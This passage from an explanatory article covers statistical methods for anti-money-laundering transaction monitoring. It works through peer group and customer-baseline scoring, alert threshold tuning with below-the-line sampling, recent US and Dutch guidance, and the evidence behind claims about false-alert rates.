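Software-made groups can also be difficult to explain to an investigator or an examiner. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2023) reviews a study in which Alexandre and Balsa used k-means to divide about 2.4 million clients of a financial institution into seven groups. They considered two groups risky, one of clients with many small transactions and one of clients with older accounts and larger transactions. They then used decision trees, which split customers by a series of simple questions, to find rules that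 approximately reproduced the groups. Bank staff presumably find it easier to work with a rule such as "more than 200 payments averaging under €50" than with a distance from the group's centre.

Another study in the same review, by Larik and Haider, used about 8.2 million transactions. It limited how far a client could be from the centre of its group, so the software could not assign a client to the nearest group when the fit was poor. It then scored each new transaction by comparing its size and frequency with those in the client's group. The researchers had no confirmed laundering cases to test the scores against.

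### When the group is mixed or too small

Suppose a bank puts 50 corner shops that each deposit about €20,000 a month in the same group as 50 supermarkets that each deposit about €180,000. The mean is €100,000 and the standard deviation about €80,000. If a corner shop suddenly deposits €170,000, its score is only +0.9. A deposit of €100,000 scores zero, although no member of the group normally deposits close to that amount. Using percentiles doesn't help, because €170,000 puts the corner shop around the middle of the group, so the bank has to put the shops and supermarkets in separate groups.

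The bank cannot keep dividing customers into smaller groups, because small groups limit how high a score can be when the customer's own amount is part of the mean and standard deviation. In a group of n members, the highest possible standard score is (n − 1) ÷ √n. For a group of five that is about 1.8, however much the customer deposits. A group needs at least 11 members before anyone can score above +3.

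Leaving the customer out of the calculation removes the ceiling, but the bank is then comparing the customer with only four others. If one of the four is closed for renovation, or is itself laundering money, the comparison is poor. The bank can widen the group, for instance from organic supermarkets to all supermarkets, but the members will be less alike. The right group size depends on how much the members differ.

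### Break point analysis and peer group analysis

In 2001 Bolton and Hand proposed two methods for finding unusual accounts without examples of known fraud. Break point analysis checks for a change in one account's behavior. Peer group analysis compares an account with those that used to behave most like it, and flags the account if its behavior departs from theirs.

Break point analysis compares a customer's recent transactions with slightly older ones. It suits card spending, which can be regular. Bolton and Hand's 2002 review describes cardholders whose cumulative spending, plotted over time, is nearly a straight line, so a jump or a change of slope is worth investigating. Some people also use one card only for petrol and another only for groceries, so an unusual kind of purchase on either card is a break even if the amount is small.

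To see why it can help to compare several transactions at once, suppose a bank looks at a shop's last 12 deposits. The older eight average €2,400 and the latest four average €2,800, with a standard deviation of €200 in both sets. A single deposit of €2,800 would score +2, which is not very remarkable. For the four together, the bank divides the difference between the averages by the uncertainty in that difference:

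(2,800 − 2,400) ÷ √(200²/8 + 200²/4) = 400 ÷ 122 ≈ 3.3

Four fairly high deposits in a row are therefore stronger evidence of a change than any one of them. As new deposits arrive, the oldest drop out of the comparison. If the shop continues at €2,800, all 12 deposits in the comparison will eventually be at the new level, and an investigator will no longer be able to see the break.

In peer group analysis, each account has its own group. Weston, Hand and colleagues (2017) explain in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group Analysis* that the method first finds accounts that have behaved similarly to the target account, then assumes that they will continue to do so. In the clusters described earlier, each customer belongs to one group whose members all share the same comparison, so a customer near the edge is compared with members on the far side. Peer group analysis avoids this because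 the bank chooses the closest accounts separately for each target.

For example, suppose a seaside café deposited about €20,000 in each month of spring, with a standard deviation of €1,000. The bank finds the five accounts whose spring deposits were most similar. In July, when the tourists arrive, those five deposit €38,000, €39,000, €40,000, €41,000 and €42,000, with a mean of €40,000 and a standard deviation of about €1,600. If the café deposits €41,000 that month, it scores +21 against its own spring deposits but only +0.6 against its peers.

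Suppose the café deposits €20,000 in July, as before. Its own history gives a score of 0, but its peer score is about −12.6. The sum is ordinary for a café, but the café's deposits should have risen with the season. The owner may have invented the takings and forgotten to adjust them for summer, or roadworks may have blocked the street. The bank would have to ask, but a uniform limit or the café's own baseline would give it no reason to.

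These methods suit card fraud better than money laundering. A card thief takes over an honest person's account, so the earlier transactions are a good guide to what is normal. In laundering, the account holder is often the criminal and may have used the account dishonestly from the start. Bolton and Hand noted in 2002 that changes in an account's behaviour may not usually be what a bank is looking for in laundering cases, but they thought that peer group analysis, and a form of break detection that Goldberg and Senator had described in 1997, could still be applied.

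### Two supermarkets

The difference matters most when a customer's own history and its peers give opposite answers. Suppose a bank's supermarkets deposit an average of €80,000 in cash a month, with a standard deviation of €20,000. The bank scores two of them:

| | Supermarket A | Supermarket B |
|---|---|---|
| Own mean | €50,000 | €200,000 |
| Own standard deviation | €5,000 | €20,000 |
| This month's deposit | €75,000 | €205,000 |
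| Score against own history | (75 − 50) ÷ 5 = +5 | (205 − 200) ÷ 20 = +0.25 |
| Score against peers | (75 − 80) ÷ 20 = −0.25 | (205 − 80) ÷ 20 = +6.25 |

Supermarket A's deposit is very unusual for A but slightly below average for a supermarket. A nearby competitor may have closed, bringing A more customers. But if the owner has begun mixing in €25,000 of drug money a month, the peer comparison will not reveal it, because A's honest takings were so low that the total is still below average.

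Supermarket B is the reverse case. Its deposit this month is almost identical to its usual one, so a system that used only B's history would not flag it, yet B deposits two and a half times as much cash as the average supermarket. FFIEC's warning about relying on history alone concerns this situation. B's small standard score shows only that its deposits have barely changed, and like the check casher that had always deposited currency, B may have been doing the wrong thing consistently.

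B may also be a much larger shop. The bank can test this by comparing cash as a share of sales. If B sells €1.4 million a month and the average supermarket sells €550,000, cash makes up about 15% of sales at both, and B's deposits look reasonable. DNB's *Post-event transactie monitoringsproces bij betaaldienstverleners* (2017), guidance for payment firms, suggests a similar comparison. Its warning signs include a merchant that receives many payments in bitcoin or through PayPal compared with other payment methods or with merchants in the same segment.

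B's score of +6.25 also depends on the bank grouping it with other supermarkets by type of business. If the bank had clustered customers by the amount of cash they deposit, B might have been grouped with department stores and wholesalers that also deposit about €200,000, and its peer score would have been close to zero. Peer group analysis has the same weakness because it selects peers by past behaviour, although it could still flag B if those peers later changed and B did not. To find a customer who has always been dishonest, the bank has to group customers at least partly by facts that the dishonesty does not affect, such as floor area, number of employees or location. It also has to check those facts, since the owner may have supplied them.

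A bank can flag a customer when either score is high. That would flag both A and B, but if B is honest, it would trigger an alert every month until somebody recorded why its deposits were large. Requiring both scores to be high would flag neither customer. Averaging the scores gives A about +2.4 and B +3.25, so a bank that investigated only scores above +4 would miss both, even though each has one score well above that. Flagging on either score seems the safest of the three methods, provided the bank records the explanations it has verified.

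Comparing a customer with its peers also has limits. DNB's guidance describes a payment firm that handled payouts of €60,000 in winnings for foreign gambling sites. When DNB asked whether this was unusual, the firm replied that such payouts were very common for these sites. DNB considered it inadequate to close an alert just because large payouts fitted the customer's profile, and expected firms also to record whether a transaction is plausible for that type of customer and sector. But a peer score might well have been low, because other gambling sites pay large winnings too. The firm could not see how much the gamblers had staked, because the sites used a different company to collect the stakes, and no score based on the payouts alone could have supplied that information.

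### Blending the two for a new customer

A new customer has a short history, and a standard score based on two or three months is unreliable. The bank can start with the peer group's mean and give more weight to the customer's own mean as the months pass:

expected amount = (n × own mean + k × peer mean) ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the number of months of history, and k is how many months of history the bank considers the peer mean to be worth (it has nothing to do with the k in k-means). Suppose Supermarket A has been a customer for only three months, with an average of €50,000, and the bank sets k at 6:

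(3 × 50,000 + 6 × 80,000) ÷ (3 + 6) = 630,000 ÷ 9 = €70,000

The expected amount was €80,000 when the account opened. It would fall to €60,000 after 12 months at €50,000, and to €56,000 after 24 months. Insurers use the same kind of formula to set premiums for customers with few past claims.

In choosing k, the bank judges how soon a customer's own behaviour should define normal. If it only wanted the most accurate forecast, it could use a standard result and set k to the month-to-month variance of a typical customer divided by the variance between customers' averages (a variance is a standard deviation squared). If the standard deviation is €5,000 for a typical supermarket's monthly deposits and €20,000 between supermarkets' averages, k is 5,000² ÷ 20,000², or about 0.06. After three months the expected amount would be about €50,600 instead of €70,000, so the bank would rely almost entirely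 on A's own deposits.

There are still good reasons to use a larger k. Three months of spring deposits can't be used to predict December's, and a new business may not have reached its normal level. A customer also controls its own deposits but not those of its peers, so a launderer who knows the bank will soon treat his deposits as normal has an incentive to start with large ones. With a larger k, the bank takes longer to do so.

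The blend can also hide illicit deposits. With an expected amount of €70,000, Supermarket A could add €20,000 of criminal cash to its usual €50,000 and match the bank's expectation exactly. Blending makes monitoring more lenient for customers who deposit less than their peers and stricter for those who deposit more. If a new customer has declared an expected amount and supported it with evidence, the bank could also give that figure some weight, which would narrow the gap between the expected amount and the customer's normal deposits.

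The formula gives only an expected amount, so the bank also needs a standard deviation to score a deposit. In the early months it can use the group's €20,000. If Supermarket B were new and had deposited €200,000 in each of its first three months, the expected amount would be €120,000, and its next deposit of €205,000 would score +4.25. After 24 months of €200,000 deposits, the expected amount would be €176,000, and the same deposit would score +1.45. The score would fall because B kept making large deposits, even if it never explained the cash. A bank that blends the two means therefore needs to keep calculating the peer score separately, even for customers it has known for years.

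## How are alert thresholds set and tuned?

A standard score of +4.25 triggers an alert only if the bank has set its threshold at 4.25 or lower. Bankers call the threshold "the line", and they call adjusting it in light of evidence "tuning". If the line is too low, investigators spend their time on honest customers. If it is too high, the bank misses criminals and may never find out, because nobody looks at activity that the system did not flag. Banks tune thresholds on scores and on amounts of money in the same way, so the example below uses amounts.

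### One round of tuning

The bank starts with a scenario, such as flagging customers who pass on more than 90% of a deposit within seven days. This example comes from *Threshold tuning of transaction monitoring models* (Vis, 2022), a master's thesis written at TU Delft and the Dutch bank Rabobank. The scenario has two thresholds, the percentage and the number of days, and criminals who wait eight days are not flagged. A simpler scenario adds up the cash each customer deposits in a calendar month.

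Next the bank splits its customers into groups. Suppose one group consists of 1,700 cafés, which produce 20,400 monthly totals a year. The scenario is new, so the bank has no investigated cases to learn from and sets the first threshold at the 98th percentile of last year's totals, which is €40,000. That threshold would have produced 408 alerts last year, or 34 a month. The bank then keeps it at €40,000 instead of flagging the top 2% each year, so the number of alerts can rise or fall.

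The 98th percentile indicates how many alerts the bank will have to handle, but it doesn't measure crime. If a tenth of the cafés launder money every month, they account for 2,040 of the totals, and 408 alerts will miss at least 1,632 of them. If none do, all 408 alerts are false. Vis therefore concentrates on new scenarios, since a bank reviewing an old threshold usually has some record of what it catches.

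After a year, the bank looks at both sides of the line. Investigators have already dealt with the 408 alerts, so the bank only has to sort their conclusions by amount. They have not looked at the unflagged totals, so the bank draws 300 at random and has investigators judge those too. Suppose they find the following:

| Cash deposited in the month | Totals in the year | Reviewed | Suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
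| Above €50,000 | 150 | 150 | 12 |
| €45,000 to €50,000 | 108 | 108 | 5 |
| €40,000 to €45,000 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Below €40,000 | 19,992 | 300 | 0 |

Bankers call the review of alerts above-the-line testing and the review of unflagged activity below-the-line testing. *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems*, a paper by Deloitte, a consultancy that develops such software, warns that wanting to keep costs down can influence how staff judge the below-the-line cases, since each suspicious one is a reason to generate more alerts. One precaution is to mix the 300 cases in with ordinary alerts without telling the investigators which are which. If they find something suspicious, the bank has to consider filing a report, as it would after an alert, because the legal test depends on what the bank suspects and not on why it looked.

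### What 300 clean cases prove

Suppose a share p of the unflagged totals is suspicious. The chance that one total drawn at random is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that all 300 are clean is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. If p were 1%, that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. If p were 2%, it would be about 0.2%. A clean sample would therefore be a rare event if p were much above 1%, and the bank can say with 95% confidence that p is no higher than about 1%. Statisticians use a shortcut for this:

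95% upper bound after n clean cases ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 300 cases the upper bound is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%, and 1% of 19,992 is about 200. The true number of misses may well be zero, but the sample cannot rule out 200. The scenario found 17 suspicious totals above the line, so it could be catching all the suspicious totals or as few as 17 out of about 217.

The bank would need 1,200 clean cases to reduce the bound to 50 misses and 3,000 to reduce it to 20. The larger sample is more than seven times the number of alerts in the whole year. If one of the 300 cases turned out to be suspicious, the bound would rise to about 1.6%, or roughly 315 misses.

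The calculation also assumes that the investigators judge cases correctly and that the sample is random. If the investigators recognise only half of the suspicious cases they see, the bound doubles to 2%, or about 400 misses. A bank that took all 300 cases from totals between €35,000 and €40,000 would learn only about that band. Vis calls this the bucket approach, and calls sampling from everything below the line the complete population approach. The bucket approach is better for deciding whether to lower the line slightly, but estimating how much the scenario misses altogether requires sampling the whole population.

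### Moving the line

In the café example, the bank could raise the line to €45,000, which would remove 150 alerts, none of them suspicious last year. By the same shortcut, up to 3 ÷ 150, or 2%, of the totals in that band could still be suspicious, so the bank might miss up to three a year. The time saved would allow another 150 below-the-line reviews. If those were clean too, the bank would have 450 clean cases, and the upper bound on misses below the old line, where most of the misses could be, would fall from about 200 to about 135.

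If the investigators had instead found three suspicious cases in the sample, all between €38,000 and €40,000, that would be a good reason to lower the threshold to €38,000. If the three cases were scattered between €4,000 and €30,000, no sensible threshold on the monthly amount would catch them. The bank should then look for what they have in common, such as cash that leaves for another country the next day, and write a scenario for that.

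Calculating the best threshold requires a value for finding a suspicious case, and there is no agreed figure. If a review costs €50 and 1% of the totals in some band are suspicious, each suspicious case found there costs €5,000, so the band is worth reviewing only if finding one is worth more than that. Deloitte considers the cost of a missed case the hardest obstacle to calculating thresholds, because regulators publish no scale of fines for misses, and it describes the usual process for setting them as rather subjective and informal. The bank also pays for the reviews while much of the benefit goes to the public, so a bank that counted only its own costs would probably set the threshold too high.

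Deloitte also points out that scenarios overlap, so a bank should not tune each one alone. Suppose a café triggers one scenario for monthly cash and another for the number of deposits. If the bank tests a higher threshold for either scenario alone, it loses nothing, because the other scenario still flags the café. But if it raises both thresholds, neither scenario flags the café. Testing the two changes together would reveal the problem.

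### The Delft and Rabobank method

Vis looked for a way to find a suitable threshold with as few reviews as possible. The bank sets a risk tolerance, the largest share of "interesting" transactions it will accept below the threshold at a stated confidence level. A transaction is interesting if an analyst thinks it deserves a closer look, which is a lower standard than suspicion. The bank samples the transactions below a candidate threshold and calculates a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true share of interesting transactions. If the top of the range is within the tolerance, the threshold is acceptable and the bank can try a higher one. If not, it tries a lower one.

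She compared five formulas for the interval. The familiar textbook formula, named after Wald, is:

share found ± 1.96 × √(share found × (1 − share found) ÷ sample size)

If the sample contains nothing interesting, the share found and the margin of error are both zero. The formula then gives a range from 0% to 0%, as if the bank had certainly missed nothing. Vis chose the Clopper-Pearson method, which works directly from the probabilities of drawing each possible number of interesting cases. In her simulations, its range contained the true share at least as often as it should, even when that share was close to zero. For 300 clean cases, it gives an upper limit of about 1.2%, which is higher than 1% because the method allows for error at both ends of the range.

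The number of reviews depends on the share of interesting cases the bank expects to find. For 95% confidence and a margin of five percentage points either way, the Clopper-Pearson method requires 94 reviews if the expected share is 5%, 264 if it is 20% and 402 if it is 50%. Vis used 264 in her experiments, which corresponds to a tolerance of 20%. At that tolerance, a threshold passes if analysts find about 39 interesting cases or fewer among the 264. That may be reasonable for cases that only deserve a closer look, but the number does not suit a bank that wants to rule out rare misses.

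She then tested five strategies for choosing which threshold to sample next. The step strategy moves through the candidate levels in order. The bisection strategy starts in the middle and discards half of the remaining levels after each test. With 20 levels and 264 reviews per test, bisection needs at most five tests, or 1,320 reviews, while testing every level would take 5,280. A more elaborate strategy divides the reviews between levels that already look good and levels the bank knows little about.

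Vis tested the strategies on three synthetic datasets, which imitated cash split into small deposits, unusual profits from derivatives and payments to high-risk countries. Because she had created the data, she knew the correct thresholds, which no bank does. She recommended bisection because it needed the fewest reviews and ended close to the correct threshold, but noted that it still needs testing on real transactions.

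Bisection could fail on real data because it assumes that the share of interesting cases below the line grows as the line rises. Suppose launderers keep their monthly deposits around €9,000, an amount that few honest customers in their group deposit. A line at €10,000 would fail the test, but a line at €30,000 might pass, because the many honest customers between the two amounts dilute the share. Bisection would then move the line up and miss the launderers.

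A low share of misses below the line is easy to achieve when nearly all customers are honest. An alternative measure is sensitivity, the share of all suspicious cases that the scenario catches. In the café example, sensitivity could be as low as 17 ÷ 217, or 8%, even though only 1% of the totals below the line are suspicious. Vis tried sensitivity in one experiment, but measuring it requires samples from both sides of the line and a more complicated calculation.

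### The cost of finer groups

The earlier sections gave good reasons for dividing customers into narrower groups, but each group then needs its own threshold and enough evidence to set it. Suppose the bank splits the cafés into ten equal groups by size and location, with about 2,000 unflagged totals in each. If it spreads its 300 reviews evenly, each group gets 30. If all 30 are clean, the upper bound on that group's miss rate is about 10%, or some 200 of its 2,000 totals. The cafés as a whole still probably contain no more than about 200 misses, but all of them could be in one group. To lower the bound to 1% in every group, the bank would have to review 3,000 cases, 300 in each.

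Each group also has few confirmed cases. The bank found 17 suspicious totals above the line, an average of fewer than two per group. Even if all ten groups were equally risky, the chance that any one of them had none of the 17 would be 0.9¹⁷, or about 17%, so the bank should expect one or two groups to have none by luck. It would be a mistake to raise those groups' thresholds because they had no confirmed cases.

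Deloitte notes that a bank normally knows only about the suspicious transactions it found itself, and that few of these relate to any one type of crime. This can hide a badly set threshold. A group with a high threshold produces few alerts and therefore few confirmed cases, which the bank may take as proof that the group is safe. Only below-the-line reviews, which check transactions under the threshold, can correct this.

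A single customer provides only 12 monthly totals a year and probably no confirmed cases, so a bank cannot tune a separate threshold for each customer from that customer's own results. It can instead score each customer against an individual baseline and flag everyone whose score exceeds the same number, such as +4. The bank can then use all the customers' deposits to test that shared threshold, provided the group is large enough.

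### Who may move the line

Anyone who can change a threshold or a customer's profile can stop an alert from appearing. If someone raises a café's expected cash from €20,000 to €60,000, deposits of €55,000 stop looking unusual. FFIEC therefore applies its controls to both thresholds and profiles. A bank's policies should define who may set or change them, few people should have access to the monitoring system, and changes should generally need approval from senior management or the officer responsible for compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act. Approval alone is not enough, since two people at bunq accepted the flower trader's new figure without evidence.

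Many banks divide the work into what Vis describes as three lines of defence. The business monitors transactions, the compliance department checks and challenges that work, and auditors check both. The FFIEC expects someone independent to validate a monitoring system by testing whether it detects potentially suspicious activity and whether management follows its own policies. In the Netherlands, a bank's compliance department and its model specialists may both be responsible for validation. The Dutch Banking Association's *Models in alert and event generation* therefore advises banks to record who owns, uses and validates each model. It counts simple business rules as models, so the advice covers a plain cash threshold.

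The same guidance does not require a bank to prove that a new model finds the same true cases as the old one. This makes sense, because such a requirement would prevent a bank from replacing a model that caught many minor cases with one that caught fewer but more serious ones. But the new model could also miss a whole type of crime that the old one caught. To address this, the Association says that the bank's models and other methods must together cover the risks the bank has identified.

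The bank also has to record why it changed or kept a threshold. A useful record covers the customers in the group, the period of the data, the old and new thresholds, how the bank drew the sample, what the investigators found, how many alerts the bank expects and who approved the decision. Someone who was not involved should be able to repeat the calculation. Deloitte says German banks review their whole system about once a year, and warns that external reviewers may treat a missing explanation as a breach of the rules. Supervisors have also penalised banks that did not review their thresholds.

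### American guidance on models

Many banks based their validation on guidance issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In 2021 the agencies added a statement on how it applied to systems for detecting money laundering. On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC withdrew both documents and issued new guidance, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, notes that banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the old framework. The Dutch Banking Association still uses the 2011 guidance's definition of a model.

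The new guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also narrows the definition of a model, excluding fixed rules that are not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. A $10,000 cash threshold that a manager chose by judgment is therefore not a model, but software that groups customers by k-means and scores them against their peers presumably is. A threshold at the 98th percentile is harder to classify, because the bank used statistics to choose the number but the rule itself is a simple comparison. The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, and the agencies plan to ask for comments on them.

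Banks still have to test their thresholds. The Bank Secrecy Act requires independent testing of a bank's anti-money laundering programme, and FFIEC's manual calls for periodic tests of thresholds and for validation. But banks now have more freedom to choose a method that suits the problem. FinCEN had never joined the old model guidance, and a week before the agencies withdrew it, FinCEN published its concern that the approach might be too burdensome and poorly suited to illicit finance.

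### FinCEN's proposal to shift effort to riskier customers

FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), a rule proposed in the Federal Register on 10 April, would require a bank to direct "more attention and resources toward higher-risk customers and activities" than toward lower-risk ones. Congress had already written this principle into the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020. FinCEN has withdrawn a 2024 proposal that would have asked banks only to take higher and lower risks into account. Commenters had complained that under that proposal examiners could still penalise a bank for doing less about low-risk customers.

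The rule is not final. FinCEN accepted comments until 9 June, and the Federal Reserve, which had not joined the other banking agencies' parallel proposal in April, published its own in July. *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster, still described the agencies' rules as proposals on 26 October. According to Morrison Foerster, banks would have 12 months to comply after a final rule, so the earliest compliance date would be in late 2027 if FinCEN keeps that period.

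The proposal would change how examiners judge a bank's choice of thresholds, without setting any itself. Suppose a bank rates students as low-risk and currency exchangers as high-risk. It raises the alert threshold for students, which removes 500 alerts a year, and spends the time saved on exchangers. Examiners would check whether this decision followed from a reasonable assessment of the bank's risks, and whether the bank knew or should have known of a shortage of resources that undermined its programme. They would not replace the bank's judgment with their own. Once a bank had properly set up its programme, its supervisor could take major action only over a significant or systemic failure to carry it out, and would first have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice.

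A bank could still face enforcement over the students. FinCEN gives the example of a bank that learns from testing that a new type of customer is high-risk but keeps treating those customers as low-risk. Its programme would not count as reasonably designed, and the higher bar for enforcement would not protect it. FinCEN also warns banks not to dismiss possible structuring as unimportant without checking whether it is connected to a more serious crime, such as drug trafficking.

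This gives a bank a reason not to test its low-risk groups, since it cannot ignore a result it never had. The words "should know" reduce that temptation, but an examiner would find it hard to show what a bank should have known about activity that nobody reviewed. If the bank saves 500 reviews by raising the threshold for students, it could use 300 of them each year on a random sample of unflagged student accounts and have 200 left for the exchangers. Without such a sample, the bank could support the higher threshold only with the rating it gave students at account opening.

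## Do customer-specific baselines produce fewer false alarms?

Launderers are so rare among a bank's customers that even a well-tuned threshold produces mostly false alerts. Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 launder money. A uniform rule flags 500 of the launderers and 2% of the 999,000 honest customers, which is 19,980 people. The bank then has 20,480 customers to investigate, and 97.6% of them are honest. The general formula is:

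false alert share = (f × H) ÷ (f × H + d × L)

Here H is the number of honest customers, L is the number of launderers, f is the false positive rate, and d is the share of launderers that the system flags. Because H is so much larger than L, better detection hardly changes the share of flagged customers who are honest. Even if the rule caught all 1,000 launderers, that share would still be 95.2%.

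Now suppose the bank switches to customer-specific baselines, which flag the same 500 launderers but only 0.5% of honest customers, or 4,995 people. The false alert share falls only slightly, to 90.9%, but investigators now review about 11 customers for each launderer they find, compared with 41 before, which cuts their work by nearly three quarters.

| System | Honest customers flagged | Launderers flagged | False alert share | Reviews per launderer found |
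|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rule | 19,980 | 500 | 97.6% | 41 |
| Baselines with the same detection | 4,995 | 500 | 90.9% | 11 |
| Uniform rule with a higher threshold | 4,995 | 200 | 96.2% | 26 |

In the last row, the bank keeps its uniform rule and raises the threshold until it flags only 4,995 honest customers. This saves as much work as baselines would but misses 300 more launderers. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a system "cuts false alerts by 75%" unless they also know how many launderers it still finds.

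The share of alerts that are false also depends on how many customers launder money. In a group of 10,000 customers of whom 500 launder money, the original rule would flag 250 launderers and 190 honest customers, so only 43% of its alerts would be false. This share is lower because the group includes more launderers, although the rule is no more accurate than before.

Customer-specific baselines do not necessarily produce fewer false alarms. Suppose the bank scores each customer's monthly total against that customer's own past and flags scores above +3. Even if the amounts were normally distributed, an honest customer would exceed +3 about once in 740 months. Honest customers have almost 12 million monthly totals a year, so they would produce about 16,200 alerts, only a fifth fewer than under the uniform rule. If the bank also scored transfers and foreign payments, it could have three times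 as many alerts. With baselines, the bank would stop flagging shops that always deposit a lot of cash, but it would start flagging students who sell a car.

### Where the "95% to 98%" figure comes from

People in the industry often say that 95% to 98% of alerts are false. Eddin, Bono and colleagues (2021) call this a false positive rate in *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs*, but they mean the false alert share. A false positive rate of 95% would mean flagging 949,050 of the 999,000 honest customers in the example.

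They took the range from Lannoo and Parlour's *Anti Money Laundering in the EU* (2021), a report for CEPS, a think tank in Brussels. The report gives the range in parentheses, without a source. Similar figures had circulated for years. Furst's 2017 guest post on a software company's blog, *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, repeated an estimate of 90% to 95% from the consultancy PwC. Jensen and Iosifidis, whose review of statistical methods appeared earlier, cite the consultancy McKinsey for a figure of over 98%.

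The 95–98% range may come from a 2018 column that the consultant Joshua Fruth wrote for Thomson Reuters Regulatory Intelligence, *Anti-money laundering controls failing to detect terrorists, cartels, and sanctioned states*. Fruth wrote that banks close over 95% of alerts in the first phase of review and that about 98% never lead to a suspicious activity report, but he gave no source for either number. Someone may have combined these figures, which describe two stages of the same process, into a single range, though no document confirms this.

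Oliver Wyman's *Cleaning up money laundering*, also from a consultancy, estimates that 90% to 95% of alerts or more are false, and that the industry had to investigate 50 to 90 million alerts in a year with 4.7 million suspicious activity reports. Dividing 4.7 million by 10% gives 47 million, and dividing it by 5% gives 94 million, so the number of alerts appears to be calculated from the estimated share rather than separate evidence for it. The calculation also assumes that every report began with an alert, although some begin with a teller or a subpoena.

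Most of these writers sell advice or software to banks that want fewer false alerts, which gives them a reason to prefer a high figure. Redhead (2021), in *The Future of Transaction Monitoring*, a paper for the SWIFT Institute, drew on published estimates and 63 interviews. He put the false alert share at roughly 70% to 95%, and the share of alerts that become reports at 2% to 10%. Two compliance professionals told him that they had seen 20% to 30% of alerts become reports. He also quotes figures from the consultancy EY that differ greatly by type of business:

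| Business line | Share of alerts that led to a report |
|---|---|
| Retail banking | 14% |
| Corporate banking | 5% |
| Wealth management | 1% |
| Capital markets | 0.2% |

A few studies give actual counts. In the data that Eddin and colleagues used, fewer than 3% of the flagged accounts were suspicious. Jensen and Iosifidis describe a US institution that reported 34 of 6,113 alerts, or 0.6%. A false-positive rate of 95% to 98% is therefore believable for some banks and low for others, but it is not believable for EY's retail banks. It is safe to say that most alerts do not lead to a report, but nobody has established a range as narrow as 95% to 98%.

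### Phone fraud and card fraud

The early evidence for customer-specific monitoring comes from fraud detection. In *Adaptive Fraud Detection* (1997), Tom Fawcett and Foster Provost studied the cloning of mobile phones, in which a criminal copies a phone's identity and makes calls at the owner's expense. Their software searched call records for signs of fraud, such as calls at certain times of day. It used these signs to build monitors that recorded how often each customer normally made such calls, and learned from past cases how much weight to give each monitor. The combined monitors outperformed detection methods that experts had built by hand.

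This supports personal profiles, but the software had also learned from known frauds what to look for, so the experiment does not show how well a baseline would do without that knowledge. Cloning also suits the method because the owner's earlier calls are honest, and an owner who sees strange calls on a bill will usually complain.

Weston and colleagues, who developed the peer group analysis described earlier, published a test of it on real card transactions in 2008. They showed that it could find fraud and proposed a performance measure that included how quickly it did so. Here too, cardholders could confirm the fraud. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, and neither measured how many false alerts a bank would get when looking for money laundering.

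### The Norwegian bank study

Jullum and colleagues (2020) worked with data from DNB, Norway's largest bank, which has no connection with the Dutch central bank of the same initials. Jensen and Iosifidis describe the data as four sets of transactions:

| Transactions | Number |
|---|---|
| Never flagged | 16,192 |
| Flagged and dismissed after a brief inquiry | 14,932 |
| Flagged and dismissed after a thorough inquiry | 1,260 |
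| Flagged and reported to the authorities | 750 |

The researchers trained a model to separate the 750 reported transactions from the rest. They used gradient boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The model's inputs covered the client's background, behaviour and earlier alerts.

The comparison with a traditional monitoring system is based on how many transactions the model had to flag to find a fixed share of the reported ones. Fixing that share avoids the problem in the last row of the first table, where a bank saves work by finding fewer launderers.

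The results indicated that a model performs better when its training data include transactions that no rule flagged. This makes sense because dismissed alerts include only legitimate transactions unusual enough to trigger a rule, so they don't represent ordinary customers well.

The bank's false positive rate cannot be calculated from this data. The two dismissed sets add up to 16,192, exactly the number of transactions that were never flagged, so the researchers presumably sampled unflagged transactions to match. A real bank has far more unflagged transactions than flagged ones. The 750 reports are 4.4% of the flagged transactions, but that is the bank's share only if the researchers used all its alerts from the period.

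The study supports using information about each client to rank transactions. But it did not test customer-specific baselines against uniform limits, because its model combined each client's behaviour with other information, including whether the client had set off earlier alerts.

### The study that reports 80% fewer false alerts

Eddin and colleagues, from the software company Feedzai and the University of Porto, tried to predict which alerts at an unnamed bank would end in a suspicious activity report. Their data was about half a million transfers that the bank's rules had flagged, between 400,000 accounts over roughly a year. A bank could use such predictions to drop the alerts least likely to lead to a report, or review them last.

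They trained their models on the oldest 60% of the data, used the next 10% to choose among 50 models, and tested the chosen model on the most recent 30%. Testing on later data is sensible because a bank would use the model on alerts generated after it was trained.

The researchers chose the 80% figure by setting the model to keep 20% of the false alerts, then measured how many of the suspicious accounts it also kept. With their best features, it kept over 90%. If 30 of 1,000 alerts were suspicious, the model would keep about 194 false alerts and 27 suspicious ones. Investigators would have 221 alerts to review, 88% of them false, and the bank would miss three suspicious cases that its rules had found.

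Part of the model resembles a customer-specific baseline. The researchers calculated about 400 figures for each account, such as the total, average and number of its transfers over periods from one day to two months. They also compared short periods with long ones, much like the ratio to a moving average, and selected the 100 or so most useful figures. With these and some basic information about each account's day, the model kept nearly 80% of the suspicious accounts.

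Adding information about other accounts raised this. Counting how many accounts each one dealt with, and how many those accounts dealt with in turn, added 11.6 percentage points. Measuring how close an account was to others already known to be suspicious added 13.4 points, and the two together added 15.5. The 13.4-point gain depends on the bank learning immediately which accounts are suspicious, but investigations take time. With a seven-day delay, that gain fell to at most 6.4 points.

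These results suggest that an account's own history is useful but incomplete. One reason is that laundering usually involves several people acting together, and each one's transactions may look ordinary until an investigator considers the whole group (Savage, Wang and colleagues, 2016, *Detection of money laundering groups using supervised learning in networks*). Ten students who each receive €900 might all fit their baselines, even if they all send the money on to the same person.

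The study also did not test the model without the account histories, so nobody can tell how much of the 80% they contributed. The bank's rules generated all the alerts and the model could only reject some of them, so it could not find customers who had never set off a rule.

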